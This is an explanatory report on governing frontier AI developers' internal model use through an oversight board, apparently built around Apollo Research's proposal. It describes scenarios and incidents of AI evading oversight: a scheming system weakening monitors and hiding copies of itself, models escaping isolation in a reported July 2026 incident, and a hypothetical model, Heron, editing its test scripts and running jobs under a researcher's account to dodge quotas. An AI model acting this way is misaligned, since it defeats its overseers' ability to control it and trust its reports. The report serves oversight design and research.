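# Oversight Boards with Authority over Frontier AI Developers' Internal Deployments

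## Internal deployment and the decisions an oversight board would make

Frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, use those models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. Their staff use the models to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Safety reviews, both the companies' own and those that governments require, have mostly been tied to public release. Since 2025, researchers have argued that someone should also have authority over how companies use models that are not yet released or never will be. One proposal is a dedicated oversight board with rights to information about the systems a company runs internally and the power to refuse, restrict or halt their use. The board could be a committee of the company's board of directors, a body outside the company, or a mix of the two.

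*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only inside the organization that developed it. A system here includes the model and the prompts and databases around it that change what it can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies the term only to tools that are already doing useful work for the company, which excludes those still under construction. In practice the distinction is blurry, because developers test and use a model while they are still changing it.

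The word "exclusively" also needs some care, because a model used only internally may later be released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech generator, Voice Engine, more than a year before the public could use it. Internal use can also continue after release, since a company can keep running a less restricted version of the same model for its own staff.

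### What sets internal systems apart

Stix and colleagues describe three features of internal deployment, beginning with the system itself. Developers normally train a public model to refuse harmful requests and add content filters and usage limits, but they can run the model internally before adding any of these safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because unrestricted models are more useful for research. There is a reasonable case for this, since the users are employees and the company controls the environment. But safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, and a failure that no customer sees does less damage to a company's reputation, so companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards for internal use.

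An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has. It might read the company's code and security arrangements, write the software that trains later models, merge that software without a human reviewer, or start jobs on the company's computing clusters. In the most extreme case, it could have permission to alter its own training and oversight mechanisms, or those of its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was conjecture, because companies had published almost nothing about the permissions they grant.

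The second feature is privileged access. A company might open a new system to all staff and contractors, to selected teams, or only to a few executives. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the system, but narrower access means fewer people know what it can do and what its users are doing with it. Some employees may also be able to change the system's behavior by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. AI systems can also be users, as when one agent calls on several others.

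The third feature, privileged application, concerns the work the system does. An employee may ask it for help with a query, or it may take over part of a project. Eventually it may work as a virtual colleague that runs whole projects or replaces a team. Stix and colleagues worry most about its use in AI research, which replaces a developer's scarcest labor and produces the next system.

### How much one developer relies on its own agents

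On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, finish research work without human help. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

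OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so part of the rise could reflect better delegation. The percentages also cover all coding agents, so they measure the company's reliance on AI more than its reliance on unreleased models. Still, other evidence also shows AI use rising. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Anthropic's own index had its Claude models leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index rests partly on Claude's own ratings.

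OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that staff still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Outsiders learn what unreleased models can do when the company chooses to announce it. For example, OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that an internal model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a major open problem in mathematics.

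### The two harms

Both harms that the proposals address become worse if AI research speeds up once AI does it. Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with a short calculation. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given level of performance requires, grows by a factor *k* each year, so that E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ. They take *k* to be 3 at the 2025 pace and suppose that internal AI researchers raise it to 9. A year of progress at the old pace then takes the time *t* for which 9ᵗ = 3, which is six months. (They call this a tripling of the rate. Since 9 is 3 squared, the pace has in fact doubled; a true tripling would make *k* 27 and cut the year to four months.)

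That was a thought experiment in April 2025. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. The Rundown AI points out that METR ran no controlled experiment and that progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer research. METR also measured benchmark results rather than algorithmic efficiency, so its estimate is close to the thought experiment's figure partly by luck. Still, a doubling is now plausible, and it shortens the time people have to examine one system before the next one replaces it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for a voluntary slowdown and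 mandatory safety rules.

In a loss of control, the AI system itself is the source of danger. A system is misaligned when its goals depart from what its developers intended, and "scheming" when it pursues such goals covertly and strategically. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells a system to improve AI research. The system does well, receives more computing power and autonomy, and meets obstacles such as reviews and human objections. Each time it gets around one and still delivers results, training rewards the evasion. The system might eventually weaken the monitoring software, hide copies of itself or pass its goals to its successors, at which point staff could find it very hard to take back control. The scenario requires several things to go wrong together, and in 2025 the evidence for scheming came from controlled tests in which models schemed clumsily. A board could still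 check whether a research agent has permission to edit the code that monitors it, and have that permission refused, without settling how likely the whole scenario is.

Power could become concentrated even without a misaligned system if an executive, a small group or the company as a whole used a very capable internal system to gain economic or political power that nobody outside could check. Rapid progress through software alone would require little new hardware, so outsiders would not see the construction and purchasing that usually reveal such advances. In the most extreme case that Stix and colleagues consider, a few people with unrestricted access to the system attempt a coup, which in the past would have needed many willing accomplices. In a less extreme case, governments come to depend on one company's systems for strategic work. These scenarios rest on argument, with no known case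 so far, but they matter greatly for how a board should be set up, because the people it would have to restrain may be the same executives to whom a safety team ordinarily reports.

### What the board would decide, and when

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review at release would have come too late to prevent the harm, which occurred while OpenAI was using the models internally.

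Even a board with authority over internal use could have missed this, depending on where its remit began. Apollo's definition of internal deployment is wide enough to include testing, since employees already have access, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research in isolated environments as one stage and internal deployment as the next. A board whose remit began at the later stage would have started work after the breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier checkpoint, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.

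For any given system, a board would have to decide:

- whether the company may use it internally at all;
- who may use it, and for what work;
- under which conditions they may use it;
- when use must stop.

Companies already have rules close to the first decision in their safety frameworks. These published policies state which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, regardless of deployment plans, so the rule covers even models the company never releases. The decision about who may use a model, and for what, is more specific. For instance, a board might let a security team use a model to find software flaws but bar the same model from working on the code that trains its successor.

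OpenAI made the other two decisions itself in response to the July incident. On July 20 it shut down the service that training ran on, then restored it with added restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused, so a halt can be partial. On August 7, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, the company restricted Astra to higher-security research environments.

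In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI's analysis counted for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving their experiments to models outside the restriction. If a board ruled on one system at a time without seeing how the others were used, the work it stopped could continue on those other systems.

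A public product has versions and release dates, and a reviewer can attach a decision to each. Kwon and Casper observe that staff can retrain an internal system and connect it to other tools continuously, with no natural checkpoint. A system approved in March may be quite different by June, so the board would also have to say which changes reopen its decision.

### How a board differs from other overseers

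Several other bodies oversee AI systems. Their titles don't reliably show how much authority they have, so it is more useful to compare what each is allowed to see and stop.

| Body | What it may see | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | What management chooses to show it | Nothing; management can reject the advice |
| Auditor | Records and controls within an agreed scope, often after the event | Nothing directly; it reports failings to the board of directors or another client |
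| Operating safety team | Test results, logs and running systems, day to day | Particular uses, within limits that management sets and can change |
| Regulator | What the law obliges the company to report or hand over | What the law allows, through orders, penalties or the courts |
| Oversight board | What it needs, without management's case-by-case consent | Any internal use, by a decision that management must carry out |

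OpenAI's arrangements combine these roles. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. On this description, the advisory group has no power to halt a deployment, however expert it is.

An operating safety team sees the most and can act within minutes, but its members work for the managers whose projects they would interrupt. Apollo's proposal therefore pairs such a team with a separate oversight board. An auditor is more independent and can establish whether the company applied a restriction, but someone else must act on the finding.

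Regulators have legal authority but the least information about internal deployments. California's SB 53, for example, gives the state summaries of the risks from internal use but not the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because a regulator needs information to know what to ask for, and only oversight could compel the company to provide it. An oversight board inside or close to the company could address this if it could find out which systems exist without relying on management. Otherwise, even a board with full power to halt deployments would in practice be an adviser, because it could rule only on the systems management chose to disclose.

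## The proposal for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board

The most detailed published design for an oversight board is the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board (IDOB), which Stix and colleagues proposed in April 2025. They pair it with an Internal Deployment Team (IDT), a group of technical staff who test systems, control access to them and monitor how people use them. The IDOB decides whether the company may use the systems and on what terms, so the people who build the safeguards don't have the final say on whether they are good enough.

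The two bodies are part of a larger package that also includes sharing information with governments and planning with them for emergencies. Stix and colleagues call their recommendations "stackable", meaning a company could adopt some and add others later. They also describe the package as a first prototype, and some of its most important details are missing.

### The three documents

Both bodies would work from three documents. The first is the company's safety framework, which Stix and colleagues would extend to internal use. Before staff could use a system, the company would have to test it for scheming and check that its controls work. Controls are safeguards meant to hold even if the system tries to get around them, such as a monitor that blocks certain commands.

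An internal usage policy would set out who may use a system and for what. Access would come in tiers, depending on what people need for their work, and the company might require security clearance for some tiers. The oversight framework would specify what the IDT and the IDOB each do and in what order.

A company needs a safety framework, a usage policy and an oversight framework because each covers something the others leave out. For example, a safety framework might require tighter controls on any model with strong hacking abilities. The usage policy would name the dozen people allowed to use that model, and the oversight framework would make someone responsible for checking that only they had access.

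### One model through the six steps

The procedure has six steps:

1. The IDT tests the system and adds safeguards.
2. The IDT reports to the IDOB, attaching a system card that describes the system's abilities, test results and safeguards.
3. The IDOB decides whether the company may use the system, and writes the usage policy for it.
4. The IDT opens access on those terms.
5. The IDOB shares information about the system with staff and government.
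6. Both bodies keep reviewing the system and how people use it.

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, which can run machine-learning experiments for several hours without help. The head of research wants to give 400 researchers access to Heron and let it start jobs on the computing cluster and merge code into the company's main codebase.

The IDT first runs the tests that the safety framework requires and finds that Heron is good enough at AI research to need stronger safeguards. In a few early tests, Heron also edits the script that checks its work. The IDT adds a monitor that reads Heron's commands before they run, then sets 60 tasks that Heron could finish faster by disabling the monitor. Heron does not tamper with the monitor in any of them.

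The IDT reports this to the board with a system card. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but here the board receives one before the researchers get access. Sixty clean runs are fairly weak evidence. By a common rule of thumb, if a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 60 runs, that limit is 5%. If researchers gave Heron 1,000 tasks a day that offered the same opportunity, it could disable the monitor 50 times a day.

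So the board asks for 540 more runs before it decides. Heron passes all of them, which brings the total to 600 and lowers the limit to 0.5%, or five times a day. Even that limit holds only if Heron behaves the same way in tests as in real work, and a scheming model might not.

The board then approves Heron with conditions. Only 40 researchers may use it, instead of 400, and the approval expires after 90 days unless the board renews it. Heron may start small jobs on the cluster, but a person must review its code before merging it. It may not change the code that monitors it or the code that trains its successor. The board writes these conditions into the usage policy.

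Next, the IDT creates accounts for the 40 researchers and removes Heron's permission to edit the protected code, so the restriction doesn't depend on everyone remembering it. The board tells the researchers the terms and warns them that Heron has edited test scripts. It sends the system card and the test results to a government agency. Stix and colleagues would share this information only with selected recipients, such as cleared staff and relevant agencies, so the board would have to decide who needs which details.

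Two months later, the company has retrained Heron several times, and one team has connected it to the cluster's job scheduler. The IDT finds in its logs that Heron has been starting jobs under a researcher's account to get around its quota. Heron has changed continuously, as Kwon and Casper describe, and the board based its approval on tests of an earlier model that didn't have access to the scheduler.

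The board withdraws the approval, the IDT closes the accounts, and Heron goes back to testing. The board also needs to find out where the work goes next, because OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that researchers may move their experiments to another model.

### Who would sit on the board

Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could consist of either outside experts appointed by the company or officials from selected government agencies. They prefer outsiders to employees because they want the board to decide independently of the company. An employee who voted against Heron would be opposing the head of research, who might have a say in that employee's pay and promotion.

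Outside experts would have more freedom, but they would still owe their seats to the company. They might also be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier systems well enough to judge them work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. The experts' independence would depend partly on their terms and on who could remove them.

Government officials wouldn't need the company's approval to keep their jobs, and they could alert other agencies quickly. But they would answer to political superiors. Officials loyal to one administration could take part in the kind of power grab the board is supposed to prevent, and seats on the board would give them early knowledge of the system and influence over who could use it. A board with both kinds of members would make it harder for either side to control the decision, though it would probably deadlock more often.

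Other proposals involve the government without putting officials on a company's board. Acharya and Delaney recommend in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the US government learn more about internal systems through expanded evaluations. The evaluations would give officials information about a model like Heron, while a seat on the IDOB would also give them a vote on it.

The US government has reportedly considered a much stricter measure. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a 30-day review during which companies would hold a model in a high-security environment and log all access to it. Citing Axios, the article adds that the company's own employees would have limited access. If those limits were strict enough, the review could halt most internal use for a month without a vote by any company board.

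AI companies disagree about how much power outsiders should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block deployment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. That power could serve some of the IDOB's functions, but only if "deployment" includes internal use, which can't be assumed. Whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

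### How the board could fail

Stix and colleagues warn that a company could disband or overrule the board. This is a serious weakness, since the board matters most when management badly wants to use a system that the board considers unsafe. Management is also used to making the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated 12 developers, found board-level risk committees at only three. In most cases, chief executives kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

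A company could make the arrangement somewhat more binding by writing it into its safety framework. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to follow the risk plans they publish. But neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans, so a company could leave the board out, or perhaps amend its plan once the board became inconvenient.

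The design also doesn't specify what happens if management refuses to carry out a board decision. Suppose the head of research asks the IDT to keep Heron running for two more weeks after the board withdraws its approval. The IDT's members are employees, and they control the accounts. If they comply, the board has no obvious recourse. Even a reliable emergency stop wouldn't help much if the only people able to use it reported to the head of research.

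*A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* offers a partial answer, though for a different kind of review body. It describes a seven-member body that reviews an AI company's government contracts. If the chief executive declines to act on a finding, a supermajority of the members can take the body's concerns to the board of directors. The company must also give the employees covered by the arrangement 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate or structure, and tell them about any unresolved findings.

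This body is weaker than the IDOB in other ways, since it cannot block a contract and six of its seven members come from inside the company. But an IDOB could adopt both rules. A company could still disband the board after thirty days' notice, but staff and directors would have time to object and would know which disputes were still open.

Management could also weaken the board without openly defying it. The 540 extra test runs in the Heron example take computing power and staff time. The design doesn't specify how the board would be funded, so it might have to ask management for the money it needs to question management's plans. Nor does it specify how members could lose their seats, so a company could potentially replace those who asked for too many tests.

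Deadlines are another gap in the proposal. Anthropic made an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model available internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. A board that met quarterly might not have met during those six weeks. The board therefore needs a deadline for its decisions and a rule for what happens if it misses one. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let management withhold information and wait, though treating it as refusal might let an understaffed board hold up harmless work. Refusal still seems the better default because it gives management a reason to provide the board with information and staff.

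Under the usual rule, a tied motion fails, so the effect of a tie depends on what the board is voting on. If the board ties on whether to approve Heron, the model stays off, but if it ties on whether to withdraw an existing approval, Heron keeps running even though half the board now thinks it should stop. Approvals that expire unless a majority renews them would reduce this problem, since a board that remained tied would end the model's use when the approval expired.

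### Whether the board would be checking its own work

The IDOB would write the usage policy and oversee compliance with it. This creates a fairly mild conflict. Regulators often both write and enforce rules, and outside members would have no obvious reason to excuse staff who broke the policy.

The board has a conflict of interest when people follow its rules and something goes wrong anyway. If Heron had done damage by using a permission the board had granted, board members would be investigating their own decision and might prefer to blame a researcher or the IDT. They could also end an embarrassing run of violations by relaxing the rule. The board can reasonably both set rules and investigate incidents, but someone else, such as internal audit or an outside auditor, should examine incidents in which the board's own rules may have been at fault.

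The IDT has a more serious conflict, because it adds the safeguards and then reports on whether they work. The board would get nearly all its information from those reports. Even capable staff can overlook weaknesses in systems they built. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and keeping them secure, and found several new vulnerabilities. A board would want someone like Rein to verify the IDT's reports before relying on them.

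### Later proposals

Researchers have since proposed other ways to govern internal deployment, mostly without criticizing the IDOB directly. Some proposals would change which systems a board covers and when it reviews them. Others would not require a board's permission.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, whether or not the public can also use them. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues reject Apollo's definition of internal deployment because of the word "exclusively". If the IDOB's remit followed that definition strictly, the board would lose its authority over Heron on the day the company released it, even if Heron kept writing the training code for the next model.

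This works better for loss of control, but it could miss some abuses of power. An executive who used an unreleased model to plan a political campaign might not be giving it a privileged task. The definition used by Delaney and colleagues would cover that case because it includes every unreleased model, along with internal versions of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. But it could miss an ordinary released model doing sensitive research. A board could avoid both gaps by covering all unreleased models and any model that does privileged work.

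Delaney and colleagues also recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. In the report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use. It would consider two sources of danger, the AI system itself and people inside the company, and assess whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

For Heron, evidence of means would include its skill at AI research. Evidence of motive would include what it does when it thinks it can disable a monitor unnoticed. Its opportunities would depend on its permissions and on how closely people watched it. These categories are useful for organizing a board's decision because opportunity is usually the easiest of the three to change. A board can have Heron's access to the cluster removed in an afternoon, while changing how Heron tends to behave may take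 weeks of retraining.

The focus on insiders also affects the fifth step of Apollo's procedure, in which the board shares information with staff. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defenses against insiders could help a malicious employee get around them, so they propose sending those details to regulators in a confidential annex. The IDOB would need a similar rule, since telling all 40 of Heron's users exactly how the company monitors them could help a malicious user avoid detection.

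The sixth step, continued review, also needs a schedule. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. They would also require a company to report new privileged uses, even if it believes its earlier safety argument still applies. Under that rule, connecting Heron to the cluster's scheduling tool might well have prompted a report before the misuse began. But significant changes may happen often, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies might rush the reports or get them wrong.

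Reports like these burden a company less than a board would, because the company doesn't have to wait for approval. For the same reason, they offer less protection. A regulator might read about a dangerous permission weeks after the company granted it. Disclosure may also lead a company to look less hard for failings it expects to publish, or to defend weak practices by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews could reduce the reluctance to disclose. An IDOB would have a similar advantage, since the IDT could report an embarrassing result to the board without publishing it.

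A fixed waiting period would also delay internal use without requiring a board to approve each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a November 2026 post by the LessWrong user annawang, proposed that lawmakers set a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would file with an auditor a hash, which is a short code that identifies the exact version of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Until the wait ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The rule would apply to model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

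The wait could grow over time because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when a model keeps memories between tasks. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but feared that developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

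Even 10 days would be much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic set aside to test Mythos Preview's alignment before making it widely available to staff. A 90-day wait would be more than twice the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal availability and its announcement. Management could pressure an IDOB by rushing its decision, and a minimum wait would help prevent that. The board would still need a deadline, because a minimum wait doesn't limit how long it may take. The hash identifies only the weights, so it would change when the company retrained Heron but not when a team connected Heron to a new tool.

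*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that it is unwise to delay a model's public release without also delaying its development and internal deployment. A company that holds back only the release can keep using the model to build a stronger one, while everyone else knows less about what is coming. This is a good argument for some check on internal use, but the IDOB could delay only internal deployment. It could stop the company from using Heron to build its successor, but staff could continue training the successor with older tools.

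Six companies have now agreed to a similar but weaker arrangement. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, formally named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

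Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies set in December. By December 31, each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its technical safety controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The team resembles the IDT, and the committee has some of the IDOB's oversight role. The auditor improves on Apollo's two-body design because it gives the committee a source of information other than the company's own staff.

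But nothing on that list requires the committee to approve a system before staff use it, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Under these commitments, the company in the example could give Heron to all 400 researchers on the first day, and the committee might not learn of any problem until an auditor reported it.

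## What the board would need to see

An oversight board's information rights let it obtain or check information without needing management's consent each time. At the weakest level, the board only receives management's reports. At the next, it can also demand more information, and at the strongest, it can send someone to check the underlying records.

In the Heron example, the board received a system card and a summary of 60 test runs, then requested 540 more runs. It never checked the logs of those runs, so it relied on the IDT's count. If the IDT had recorded a crashed run as a clean one, the board could have kept asking follow-up questions and received the same wrong answer.

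METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the grades differ in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the company's August 2026 report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. For a review of the February report, METR (2026) also received non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as negative, and that the survey was weak evidence anyway because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

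The most thorough of these exercises was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data. METR's access was generous, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. A board would need a right to the information, because management is most likely to refuse a request when the answer might lead the board to stop something.

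### Five kinds of information

The board would need an inventory of every model the company uses internally. The teams that run the computing clusters are best placed to compile it, but they might leave out a model because it is still in training or is an unrestricted copy of one already listed. Such omissions can change a conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

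The board could check the inventory against computing records, since a model that answers thousands of staff requests a day would show up in them. Each entry should give the date when most employees gained access. Brinsa explains that this date lets an outsider place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the company's public ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models but refers to one model only as "Model 2". A board deciding who may use that model would need to know which one it is.

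The board would get test results from the IDT, which would often be under pressure to finish quickly. The IDT might leave out an awkward test, or its tests might no longer be informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. If the board approved the list of tests before the IDT ran them, a missing result would stand out. Someone outside the IDT could also repeat a sample of the tests.

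Companies have mostly arranged outside testing around launches. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. OpenAI also coordinated outside tests of GPT-5 for scheming and subverting oversight, which a board would want done before internal use. But a model the company never plans to launch has no launch candidate, so the board would need authority to order those tests itself.

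Software generates most usage and permission records, which makes them harder to slant, but they can still mislead. For example, Heron's jobs appeared in the logs under a researcher's name. A permission list might also show that Heron cannot edit the monitoring code even though a tool connected to Heron can. The best check is to have a tester use Heron's account to attempt a forbidden action, then see whether the controls block it and the log records it. Neither Heron nor the research teams should be able to edit that log.

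Someone has to notice an incident or near miss before it can be reported, and sometimes that takes a long time. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Staff may also delay a report until they understand the cause, or decide that a near miss doesn't need to be reported.

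Even a falling number of incidents could mislead the board. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR recommends analyzing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If the company trained Heron to stop editing test scripts, the training might have fixed the problem or taught Heron to edit them less visibly. The board could have someone read a random sample of the monitor's alerts and count how many should have become incident reports. It could also stage a harmless incident and time how long the news takes to reach the board.

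Employees may notice problems before any monitor does, but their concerns often go through the managers of the projects involved, who may soften or drop them. Employees therefore need a way to reach the board directly. California's SB 53 provides part of this by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

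However, SB 53 reserves the channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who noticed something odd while using Heron might not qualify. An oversight board separate from the board of directors wouldn't automatically receive the reports. The reports may also come only once a quarter, while Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use.

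Anonymity is also hard to preserve when only 40 people use a model, because the details of a complaint can identify who made it. If the board hears no complaints, that could mean nothing has gone wrong or that people are afraid to speak. Confidential interviews with a sample of staff, by someone outside management, would help the board find out which.

### Internal audit

A part-time board couldn't carry out all these checks itself. Many large companies already have an internal audit function, a team separate from operations that checks whether controls work and reports to the board of directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing outside checks covered AI developers' governance or compliance with their safety frameworks. Those checks also largely excluded internal use before release.

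The company would first have to choose what to audit. For Heron, the options might look like this:

| Level | What auditors might ask about Heron | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tampering tests measure what the IDT thinks they measure? | Most direct evidence on capabilities, but costly and quickly out of date |
| System | Do the monitor and access controls work in daily use? | Findings last longer, at moderate cost and disruption |
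| Governance | Did anyone ignore an expiry date or overrule the board? | Cheap and stable, but says little about Heron itself |

Gomez and colleagues warn that model-level audits may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. A board that already receives test results would probably learn most from system-level audits, which check whether the company enforces the limits the board has set. Combining audits at all three levels gives the board the most complete information but also costs the most.

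The second choice is who does the work. An in-house team knows the company and exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but its members may be reluctant to embarrass their colleagues. An outside firm is more independent, but sensitive information must leave the company or outsiders must come in. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where an internal chief audit executive leads the work and brings in outside specialists. The executive could restrict the most sensitive material to a few people and still have outsiders test the company's conclusions.

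Annual audits would be too slow on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit could miss three generations of models. Continuous checks are more timely but take more of the safety and development teams' time. A company could monitor access logs continuously, audit its controls every quarter, and order a quick review whenever a model like Heron gets a powerful new permission.

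The oversight board's access to audit findings also depends on reporting lines. Usually, the chief audit executive proposes an audit plan and the board of directors approves it. If the oversight board is a committee of directors, it can receive the findings directly, which would also help the directors meet their legal duty to monitor the company. A board outside the company would need a written right to the same findings and a say in the plan. In either case, the chief executive shouldn't be able to fire the chief audit executive for an unwelcome finding. The White House accord adds an external auditor, but that auditor would also need access to internal systems to help this kind of board.

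### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's, on agreed terms. Unlike an internal auditor, the assessor works for another organization and often publishes findings. The terms determine how much the assessor can see and how much control the developer has over what the assessor publishes.

Until recently, companies kept much of that control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Both companies announced new terms in the autumn, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*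 (November 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning, through a remote connection | Required review and approval |
| Anthropic and METR, older terms | Internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Employee-like access for six METR staff | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
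| OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Using several assessors lets each specialize and makes the company less dependent on one organization's judgment. But an assessor confined to an agreed scope could miss a model that the agreement doesn't mention. METR has broader access at Anthropic, which would make such a model easier to find, though Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Publication delays are a particular problem for internal deployment, since the company can keep using the model while the public waits. OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

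Money can affect independence too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. METR had other funds, having raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

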